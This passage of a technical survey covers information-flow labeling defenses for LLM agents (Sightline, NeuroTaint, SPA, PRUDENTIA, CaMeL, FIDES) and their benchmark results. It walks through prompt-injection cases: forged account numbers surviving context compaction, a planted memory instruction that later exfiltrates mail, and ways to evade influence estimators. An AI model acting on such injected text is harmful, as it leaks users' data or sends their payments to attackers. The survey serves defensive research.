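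Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant regions. The other runs a small open model over the history and a draft of the next message, then feeds statistics about its attention to a small neural network. This network classified only 81% of its test data correctly. But the system masks whatever the screener leaves out, so they argue that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security.

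The evaluation used 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-calling agents, with GPT-4o as the agent. The system stopped every attack that violated the policy. It failed to track one case because the possible injection was in text labeled as the user's own. Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% and 7.4%, respectively.

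In a separate set of 37 privacy tests, the language-model screener led to needless confirmation requests in 3 cases, versus 11 for a system that always requested confirmation. In 4 cases, the screener missed the need for a request. The private data stays masked by design when this happens, so the usual result is a failed task rather than a leak.

Both methods let restricted data influence which inputs the model receives, so the claim that screening mistakes are harmless is not quite right. Suppose the screener treats Bob's list of wholesale prices as relevant only when it contains a very low price. The agent then stops for confirmation if the list contains such a price and publishes its text if it doesn't, so an outsider who sees the page appear learns one bit about the prices. An outsider whose message affects the screener may also be able to choose between an action taken without the message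 and one that waits for Bob. More labels create more such choices, but this still gives an attacker much less power than dictating the action.

An attacker can also make the agent less useful. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that distracting content could prevent their system from ever improving a label. They suggest giving unlabeled documents the most restrictive label, while Zhong and colleagues treat unlabeled regions as public and trusted, which would be a dangerous default for a web page.

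Neither method can remove a label from data that the task needs. Bob's agent, for example, cannot decide on a refund without the customer's message. AgentDojo's Slack tasks often require acting on untrusted websites, and even without attacks, the agent completed only 22% of them with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks inherently unsafe without user confirmation, but their test skipped the blocked calls instead of asking for it.

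Influence estimates are also unnecessary when the system knows in advance which label the output must have. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the system can then skip the search and give the model only the permitted documents. Many clicks meet this condition. For example, the policy for a Save button is fixed before the agent sees the page.

### Trusting the estimate itself

Each of Zhong and colleagues' two screeners runs extra models, which roughly doubled the cost and running time on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating the answer again by setting the label directly from the estimate.

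Sightline replays a finished model call once and records how much attention the output paid to each input in every head. A head may attend to an input without using it, so Xu and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize the attention patterns that indicate use. For the correct answers, they used the majority vote of three other language models. They set the regression's threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the average share of missed flows below a chosen level if new calls resemble the ones used for calibration.

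The first test of Sightline used model calls from 2,103 groups of related software repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so the join rule was right about the rest. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of true flows, Sightline dropped 43.9% to 65.6% of the inputs that did not reach the output, depending on the model.

They then replayed AgentDojo runs by an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared methods on 120 steps that contained tool calls. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels that the join rule had attached from inputs that did not affect the call), while the next best method removed 38.3%. Sightline's episode miss rate, the average chance of missing a true flow in a randomly chosen run, was 3.9%. A policy that blocked consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack, though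 with so few calls the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

Removing half of the unnecessary labels doesn't unblock half of the unnecessarily blocked actions. If three irrelevant inputs each make a click untrusted, the system has to drop all three labels before it can allow the click. In this test, Xu and colleagues measured labels and attacks, but not how many more tasks the agent completed.

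The more serious objection is that an attacker could make the estimate of influence wrong. Sightline bases its estimate partly on the message, which the attacker chooses, so its miss rate could be higher under attack than the 3.9% average over benchmark runs.

Xu and colleagues' own proofs show why a weak signal cannot rule out influence. For one attention head, they bound the effect that a small change at position s has on the head's output at position t:

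effect ≤ aₜₛ · cₜₛ

Here aₜₛ is the attention from t to s, and cₜₛ depends on the head's other quantities. If the attention is zero, a small change has no effect through that head, but a large change can alter the attention. In the paper's example, the attention to an input with value u is 1/(1 + e^(−20u)). When u is −1, the attention is about 0.000000002, so the input seems irrelevant. When u is 1, the attention is almost 1 and the output flips. The paper compares this to a branch that a program doesn't take, which can also mislead an ordinary taint tracker.

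Other kinds of evidence have their own blind spots. Xu and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a true flow above a non-flow, where 50% is guessing:

| Evidence of influence | Where it fails | Score in that case | Sightline's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an input and see whether the output becomes less likely | The same content appears elsewhere in the context | 54.0–68.8% | 99.0–100.0% |
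| Make tiny changes to an input's numerical form and measure the effect | The model is almost certain of its output | 62.5–75.3% | 90.9–96.0% |

The second case matters for an agent that clicks, because choosing an obvious button is likely to be a short and confident decision. Sightline is also weaker on confident outputs. When Xu and colleagues set it to miss 5% of true flows overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth.

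The method in the table's second row comes from *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a target of zero flow is too strict for language models because any token may weakly affect any later one. *GIF* instead measures the flow in bits. In its example, an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the instruction and 27 to the employer's hiring criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that the measure does not underestimate the flow for sufficiently small changes to the input's numerical form. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who replaces whole sentences, since that is not a small change. Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall in their own tests, so the weaker results above may partly reflect the different tasks and Xu and colleagues' reimplementation.

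To fool these estimates, an attacker would have to write text that changes the agent's action while appearing to have no effect, and these two aims may conflict. All 11,746 true flows that Xu and colleagues examined on Qwen3-8B received at least 1% of the attention in at least 11 heads. This is encouraging, but the result comes from ordinary data, and they did not test an attacker trying to evade Sightline. Until someone does, a system should not relabel an untrusted click as trusted based on an estimate alone when the click can move money.

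### Auditing finished runs

Estimates are safer where no permission depends on them. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang et al., 2026) introduced NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It can help an investigator find which web page caused a bad payment, but it cannot stop the payment.

NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph, with a node for each tool call and edges that record where data went next. It saves labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can still trace a note that the agent reads back in a session days later. When the graph connects an untrusted source to a sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for copied or similar text. If it finds none, it tests for an implicit flow by replacing the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asking a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. For Bob's refund,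 it would replace the customer's message and ask whether the agent would still have pressed Refund.

The test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and it removes only one source at a time. If two messages each gave the agent enough reason to press Refund, removing either one would not change the action, and a correct judge would clear both. Repeated content causes the same weakness in other removal tests.

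Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half contain a flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint's overall F1 was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. Some of the detailed results were:

| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit flows | 40 | 37 found | 17 found |
| Flows across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 found | 5 found |
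| Source and sink present, but no flow | 140 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |
| Source and sink on the same topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

The second and third rows show the main benefits, since a path from source to sink is by itself weak evidence that anything flowed along it, and an ordinary tracker loses its labels between sessions. The last row shows that NeuroTaint can report influence where there is only similarity.

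FIDES was a weak baseline in this setup, so the comparison with it is less informative than the overall scores suggest. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have an F1 of 0.667, higher than FIDES's. A strict join over everything in the context should also catch implicit flows, yet the tested version of FIDES missed 23 of 40. It flagged nothing on four frameworks, including both browser agents, which suggests that it was not working as intended there. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58 and NeuroTaint's about 0.93. NeuroTaint still did much better, but the benchmark's designers also designed NeuroTaint.

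An audit can also narrow what a second reviewer has to check. NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, of which 187 contained real flows. When Cai and colleagues gave all 203 to Claude Opus 4.6, it classified 179 of the 187 as unsafe and dismissed all 16 false alarms.

During a run, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) first uses conservative tracking to find every protected record that could have affected an output. A separate model then compares those records with the proposed output and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". A filter that inspected only the outgoing text would not have those records. This model can still make mistakes, so its approval declassifies the output but does not prove that nothing leaked.

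### From text to screenshots

Siddiqui, Zhong, Xu, Cai and their colleagues all worked with text, and none tested whether a method can trace a click back to a region of a screenshot. Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks through images. Their benchmark includes two browser agents, on which NeuroTaint found all 20 flows and raised two false alarms. However, the sources in those tests were the results of browsing tools.

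The text methods would need changes before they could work on a screenshot. Many vision-language models first pass the image through an encoder in which patches exchange information. The entry that the language model receives for the Save button may therefore already contain information from the advertisement beside it. Measuring attention to the button's entry would then not isolate the button's influence, and deleting the advertisement's entries after encoding would not remove all of the advertisement's information. Without a more detailed analysis of the encoder, every entry from the image needs the join of all the labels on the screen.

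Removal tests are also harder because an agent often keeps several recent screenshots in its history. If a review appears in three of them, covering it in the latest one leaves two copies, and the click may stay the same even though the review caused it. The system would have to cover the review in every screenshot before the encoder runs, and remove any notes the agent made about it. Even then, the size of the covered rectangle could show how long the review was.

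## How much useful work does tainting block, and where do labels get lost?

Nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so a system that needs a guarantee must label each output with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. How much useful work this blocks depends on what the agent has to do afterward. A six-step chore is enough to show the problem.

Bob tells his agent to find out which day his clay supplier will deliver, put the day in his calendar, and change the opening hours on the shop's front page to 9 to 5. The supplier sent the delivery day by email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules that fit this case. The agent may take actions with real consequences only in a trusted context, and it may send data only to recipients who are allowed to see it. It may read and scroll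 freely.

| Step | Action | Label of the context when the agent chooses it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the settings page and read the current hours | trusted, public | allowed |
| 2 | Open the inbox and take a screenshot | trusted, public | allowed |
| 3 | Scroll to the supplier's email | untrusted, secret | allowed |
| 4 | Tell Bob the delivery day | untrusted, secret | allowed, because Bob may see his own mail |
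| 5 | Enter the day in Bob's calendar | untrusted, secret | refused, because the context is untrusted |
| 6 | Publish the new opening hours | untrusted, secret | refused, because the context is untrusted and the page is public |

The screenshot in step 2 changes everything after it, because the inbox is private and outsiders wrote the mail in it.

The two refusals have different causes. The email determines what goes into the calendar, so the label in step 5 is correct and Bob has to make an exception. The opening hours came only from Bob's instruction, so step 6 is a case of overtainting. The policy would have allowed it if the agent had published the hours before opening the inbox.

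### Why a screenshot taints more than a tool result

With an email tool, the agent could have requested only the supplier's message. The system could then have stored it in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner can't see. The planner's context would have stayed trusted, so the system would have allowed step 6. It would also have allowed step 5 if the policy let calendar entries contain untrusted text.

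A screenshot of the inbox shows the sender and subject of every message in view, whether or not the task needs them, and gives the system no separate values to store. It also stays in the agent's context after the agent has moved on. The agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) kept the last ten turns in its context.

A policy can exempt a tool that only reads mail, but not clicks, because a click's effect depends on the page. Seip and colleagues therefore treat every click and keystroke as consequential. In their browser tests, Kolluri and colleagues do the same for clicking, typing, pressing keys, opening an address and moving between pages, and exempt only a few actions such as hovering and scrolling. Under these rules, Bob's agent couldn't even click on the supplier's email after step 2.

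Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen would keep the context trusted, but labeling can cause overtainting by marking trusted elements as untrusted. Seip and colleagues start with everything hidden and reveal only what their rules identify as trusted. This hid 56% to 77% of the elements that people had labeled as trusted, depending on the model that wrote the rules and the set of screens.

### How much work the checks stop

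Cai and colleagues counted false alarms, which show that labels spread too far but not how many tasks fail as a result. *SPA* measured the effect on whole tasks. Its planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A checker then follows the labels through every step, including both branches of each condition. If any tool call breaks the policy, the request fails without a retry. On the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, these checks lowered the completion rate in the absence of attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

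Many of those rejections are like step 5, where the task really does depend on outside data. With the label checks turned off, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, because tool output could not change a plan that was already complete. The checks stopped those four, but on this benchmark that small gain doesn't justify losing 24 points of completion. An agent that could revise a rejected plan would probably lose less. The checks may matter more for an agent that replans after every screenshot, because it doesn't have a fixed plan to protect it.

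### A simulation of label creep

Dividing the work among several agents can contain a label. If one agent reads Bob's inbox and another edits the front page, the second agent's context can stay clean. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested how much this helps. Their simulator contains no language model, so it can run millions of cases.

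Each simulated task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The simulator assigns every call to one agent and marks some calls as sensitive. An agent that makes a sensitive call or receives sensitive context carries the sensitive label for the rest of the task. If two agents have no direct link, messages between them travel along the shortest path, and every agent that relays sensitive context also takes the label.

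Gregory and colleagues measured utility loss as the share of calls that the label touches:

L = (calls that introduce the sensitive label or run under it) / (all calls)

They also calculated the loss in an ideal network, which has exactly the direct links that the task needs. The excess loss is the difference between the two:

L_excess = L(actual network) − L(ideal network)

The main experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. The networks were a mesh (every agent linked to every other), a star with a central coordinator, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks. For tasks with too many possible orders to list, the simulator sampled 10,000 combinations of call order and message delivery.

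With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh matched the ideal network. Across nine networks, utility loss fell as density (the share of possible links that exist) rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96, and it increased with average path length, with a rank correlation of 0.87. In separate tests with one sensitive call, the excess loss grew as tasks went from 4 calls to 20.

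Adding agents reduced the loss, because each new agent has a separate context. But every link needs monitoring, and a mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. A sparser random network came close to the mesh with far fewer links. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents lowered the loss in every network. It helped the ideal network most, so the others' excess loss relative to it rose.

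Even the ideal network lost utility, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent the loss and that systems will also need ways to declassify data. The result follows partly from the definition of loss, which counts every sensitive call wherever it runs, so four sensitive calls in a task of 20 calls guarantee a loss of at least 20%. The strong correlations also depend on the assumption that an agent takes the label of any message it passes on. Real software could forward a message without showing it to the forwarding agent's model.

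Bob has only one agent. If b of m calls are sensitive and their positions are random, the first one comes on average at position (m + 1)/(b + 1), and every call from there on counts. Under the simulator's assumptions, the expected loss for a single agent is then:

L = b(m + 1) / (m(b + 1))

For 20 calls, this gives 52.5% with one sensitive call and 84% with four. The measure counts five of the six steps in Bob's chore as lost, but the policy refused only two. It therefore shows how far a label spreads but overstates how much work the label blocks. It also averages over the order of the calls, whereas an agent that knew the policy could choose an order that loses fewer of them.

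### Counting approvals

A refusal need not end the task, because the system can ask Bob for approval. Many products already work this way. Kolluri and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which reads without permission but requires the user to approve other tool calls. They argue that earlier evaluations exaggerated how much useful work labels block by comparing a labeled agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected agent that in practice had unlimited approval.

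They propose two measures. Let τᵢ be the agent's sequence of tool calls on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that break the policy and so need approval. The first measure, human-in-the-loop (HITL) load, adds up the approvals over all completed tasks. The second, the task completion rate at k, is the share of n tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), over completed tasks

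TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

Bob's chore needs two approvals in the order shown, so it counts toward TCR@2 but not TCR@1. If the agent publishes the hours first, the chore needs only one approval.

Their agent, PRUDENTIA, tries to find such plans. It runs on top of FIDES, which hides untrusted tool results in variables but doesn't give the planner the policy. PRUDENTIA adds the policy to each tool's description and shows the planner the current label on its context. Before opening a variable, the planner should call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents, and list the calls it expects to make next. It can then accept the taint or ask the user to endorse the contents.

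Whether the agent should endorse data or accept the taint depends on what it has to do next. If a harmless email lists ten chores that each need a consequential action, opening it without endorsement would lead to ten approval requests, while endorsing it takes one. In another case, the agent had to summarize calendar entries and find a password-reset link. No consequential action would follow, so it accepted the taint and finished without interrupting anyone.

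Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent asks before every consequential call, and the second asks only when the labels break the policy. These are the averages of five runs with GPT-5:

| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
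| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Labels alone cut approvals by about a fifth without changing which tasks the agent completed. Planning around the labels required about five sixths fewer approvals than FIDES. But the benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals against 7.8 for FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help, 42.5% against 50.3%. The approval count also leaves out failed tasks, which can make a weak agent look better than it is, so completion rates are the safer comparison.

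On WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents, the basic agent needed 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task on average, depending on the site and model. PRUDENTIA needed none. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases and never diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. However, the tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, and neither requires reading what a stranger wrote. The agent also worked from an accessibility tree with the user-written fields already marked as untrusted, so it didn't have to find those fields in a screenshot.

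The planning is expensive. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, GPT-4o cost about 3.9 cents per task with PRUDENTIA, 1.5 cents with FIDES, and 0.4 cents with labels alone. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

No people took part in these tests, which assumed that a user would approve every harmless request and stop every attack. People who see many requests start approving them without looking, so fewer requests should help. However, if Bob carelessly endorsed the email with ten chores, he would allow all ten actions at once and lose the ten chances to notice something wrong that separate requests would give him.

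### Labels that disappear between sessions

A system that blocks harmless actions can still permit harmful ones, because many agents store information without its labels. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory in one session. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. If the tracker resets between sessions, the forecast has lost its confidential label, so the tracker doesn't flag its use in the report. FIDES has this weakness because it erases its labels when a run ends, according to *MemLineage* (2026).

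Attackers can exploit the gap. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant with four kinds of memory. A malicious email made the assistant save an instruction that had no effect until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as taxes or health. The assistant then sent the user's message to the attacker. Even after 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. Four defenses lowered the rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, and the strictest lowered it to zero in every configuration. The defenses also prevented the assistant from completing some legitimate tasks. The size of this loss varied widely and was sometimes prohibitive.

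One label for the agent's whole memory would be safe but nearly useless, because saving a single web page would make all of it permanently untrusted. Newer designs, such as *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), label each item separately. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the join rule by giving a new memory item the lowest authority of the items it came from. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions that the owner has since withdrawn. *PerMIT* (2026) gives the planner only an opaque reference to an untrusted item. The item's text can become trusted only if the system shows it to the user and the user confirms it. The system then saves a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

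A missing label matters less when the system treats unlabeled data as untrusted. *PerMIT* returns the same kind of reference for untrusted, unknown and nonexistent items, so an item that has lost its record stays hidden. The drawback is again overtainting, because Bob's own notes would be hidden from the planner if they lost their labels.

### How SPA carries labels from one request to the next

A persistent agent has to keep track of what it has stored without reading the contents. For each result, *SPA* saves the value, its label and a description in three separate places. The planner receives only the description, which gives the value's format, what it represents, why the agent obtained it and which request produced it. A planning call writes the explanatory parts before any tool runs, so text from a result, such as an invoice, can't get into them.

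Suppose Bob asks on Monday for an invoice from Acme and on Tuesday says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The planner finds a description that fits and writes a step to retrieve the value. Retrieval restores the stored label and joins it with the program-counter label:

label(x) = stored label ⊔ pc

If the invoice was untrusted on Monday, its account number is still untrusted on Tuesday, so a payment tool that requires a trusted account will reject it. Bob then has to confirm the account number or supply it himself.

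To test this, *SPA* split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests. Later requests retrieved the right stored result in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. These figures exclude cases in which the earlier request had stored nothing, and counting those as failures lowers them to 80.1% and 73.4%. Hiding the contents therefore did little harm to reuse. The label checks did much more harm, lowering task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

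The attack results are less informative because only 0.3% of attacks succeeded even without label checks. The rate was still only 0.6% when later planners could read the stored contents. *SPA* acknowledges that its attack barely tests delayed instructions. Das and colleagues' attack would be a much harder test.

### Summaries that count as the user's words

Labels can also disappear within a single session. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, the software around the model replaces the earlier turns with a summary, a step called context compaction. The summary combines Bob's words with text from web pages and emails, so under the join rule it should be untrusted.

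Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents. In every one, the agent inserted the summary as a user message. Text from a stranger's document that reached the summary therefore took the position that other software reserves for the user.

This defeats defenses that take their permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, reads the latest user message and writes a list of allowed tool calls before any tool runs. Its own software writes the list once per session, which keeps the summary from affecting it but doesn't suit long sessions. The agent completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the list was fixed at the first request, against 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new list for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore had Progent write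 a new list each time, and after a compaction it based the list on the summary.

In the most telling test, the user first gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice, written by an attacker, gives a different account number but contains no instruction. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A permission list based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or 59% when a stronger model wrote the list. When the list was based on the user's own words, neither model's list ever allowed that payment. In a follow-up, an agent working under the summary-based permissions completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

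Better summaries would not solve this. The newer summarizing models did flag injected instructions, in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged false data, because an account number in a forged notice looks like one in a real notice. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here p_L is the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A is the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If the forgery is perfect, the distance is zero, and the system must accept forged values as often as real ones. A label avoids this limit because it records who wrote the text.

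The remedy gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the message unchanged through every compaction. Progent receives the complete list of these messages in order, or nothing if a check fails, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked runs without this protection, 18 permission lists included the attacker and 7 attacks succeeded. With it, no list included the attacker, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary, and the agent completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of 9. Each check took less than half a millisecond.

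In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change by having Codex's action reviewer attribute summaries to the assistant. In tests within a single process, a filter built on the same idea gave Progent the same text as the tagged messages did. The filter failed when old messages passed through a file the agent could edit, because an attacker could replay them.

Keeping Bob's messages separate would also reduce overtainting in an agent that reads screens. If his instruction is kept only in a summary of ten screenshots, it takes the join of all their labels, so the opening hours he dictated become untrusted and secret. An instruction stored separately keeps its original label. But this doesn't help when Bob writes only "pay the invoice", because the account number has to come from the invoice. Fei and colleagues suggest that tools could sign their outputs to establish where such values came from,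 but an ordinary screenshot of an invoice has no signature to check.

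## How do label-based defenses work for agents that call text tools?

Tool results are easier to label than screens, so researchers built the main label-based defenses for tool-calling agents first and adapted them to screens later.

### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into a planner and a quarantined model. An ordinary software controller passes material between them.

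If Bob asks for a summary of his latest email, the planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2, and signals to the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to Bob. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can pass its output to the planner after checking that it is on the list.

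Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the planner.

It also had a gap that he did not notice at the time. Suppose Bob asks the assistant to send a document to the address in his meeting notes. The planner calls the quarantined model to find the address, but an attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the steps Bob wanted but sends the document to the attacker. The pattern stops untrusted text from choosing the action, but doesn't check the explicit flow of untrusted text into the action's arguments.

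*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) added integrity labels. The planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format, and a rule-based executor carries out each step. A security monitor gives each piece of output the join of the labels on the inputs used to produce it. Before the next planning call, the monitor passes only the trusted pieces to the planner.

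In one example, a user asks the agent to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner the colleagues' emails, so the planner can decide from the real figures, but replaces the attacker's email with a reference.

Wu and colleagues define security by comparing two collections of data, Q₁ and Q₂, that have the same trusted part. For every query q and every sequence of steps π, the system must satisfy:

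Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

This guarantee is probabilistic noninterference for integrity, but it covers only the steps. An attacker may still change the data inside a permitted step, as in the dual-LLM pattern. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* also objects that the working system lets implicit flows affect the plan, despite the proof. This could happen when a step fails, because the planner then writes a new one, and untrusted data may determine whether the step fails.

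### CaMeL writes the whole program first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks the data as well as the steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request much like this one from Bob: "Find the accountant's address in my last email and send her a summary of that email."

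The planner turns this into a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", mail, EmailAddress)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarize this email", mail, Text)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planner writes the program from Bob's request and the tool descriptions, before any tool runs. It never sees the email.
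2. A custom interpreter runs the program line by line. When it fetches the email, it records where the email came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, and they serve as labels.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address and a summary. The first answer has to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter notes that both answers came from `mail`, so both inherit its restrictions.
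5. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. Suppose the policy requires a trusted recipient who may read the body. The address came from an outsider's email, so unless Bob's policy already lists it as a known address, the system asks him to approve it.

An attacker who wrote the email can choose the address that appears in the approval request, but can't add a fifth line to the program or skip the check. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the first protection control-flow integrity, which means that the run must follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select a branch that the planner wrote, which can leak a little information, but it can't create a new branch. The policy check is still necessary because, without it, the unaltered program would send the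 summary to the attacker's address.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The quarantined model's task is easier than the planner's, so a small model on Bob's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then see his request but not his mail.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge, however, that users must specify and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

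### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, the Microsoft defense from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the planner chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. FIDES changes how much of each result the planner sees.

FIDES labels every message, variable and tool argument. The confidentiality part of a label can be a list of permitted readers, and the join of two lists contains only the people on both. If Bob and Ann may read one email and Bob and Carl may read another, only Bob may read text based on both emails.

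With Bob's request about the accountant, FIDES would proceed like this:

1. The planner reads the request, which is trusted, and calls the tool that fetches the last email.
2. The tool returns the email in separately labeled fields. The mail system generated the date, so the date can be trusted, but an outsider wrote the subject and the body. FIDES shows the planner the date and replaces the other two fields with variable names, because reading them would make the planner's context untrusted. The design can also hide fields because of their confidentiality, although the tested version used only integrity for this.
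3. The planner calls `query_llm`, a quarantined model, and asks it to find the address in the body variable. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on the planner's context and the body. A second query produces the summary in the same way.
4. The planner calls `send_email` with the two variable names. FIDES fills in their contents and checks the policy.

The planner hasn't read anything an outsider wrote, so its decision to send an email is trusted. The arguments have their own labels, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted body. The accountant's address fails this test, as it did in CaMeL. A confidentiality policy would also require everyone who receives the summary to be on the summary's list of readers, and the accountant isn't on it if the email being summarized went only to Bob. If Bob had typed her address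 himself, the integrity check would pass and only the reader list would block the email.

The two designs differ most when the next step depends on what the email contains. CaMeL's planner has to write a branch for each possibility in advance. FIDES's planner can wait for the result and then open a variable with a tool called `inspect`, though this taints its context.

FIDES offers a less costly way to look. Suppose Bob wants a calendar entry if any of his last three emails requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer and inspects only that. FIDES adds the type of the answer to its label, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

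yes/no ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A policy may let a single bit from an untrusted email influence the calendar while refusing free text from that email. A second query can then extract the meeting's details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The FIDES experiments left out these typed answers because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them.

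### What the benchmark scores mean

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. To test security, it combines a user task with an attacker's goal, plants an instruction in data the agent may read, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo has no labels, so the FIDES team had to add them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Every attack was therefore labeled correctly, which no real deployment can count on. The experiment tests how well FIDES works with correct labels but gives no evidence about how to label data correctly in the first place.

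These are the completion rates without attacks, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed about 84% of tasks without checks and about 42% with them. FIDES, with the same checks, completed about 50%. The paper emphasizes this 8-point gain over the basic agent with checks, but FIDES's completion rate was still about 34 points below that of the basic agent without them.

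Part of that loss came from GPT-4o's clumsy use of variables. In the travel tasks, many tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the checks didn't lower the basic agent's score. FIDES, however, had to handle variables it didn't need. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Without policy checks, it came within 6.3 points of the basic agent across all tasks.

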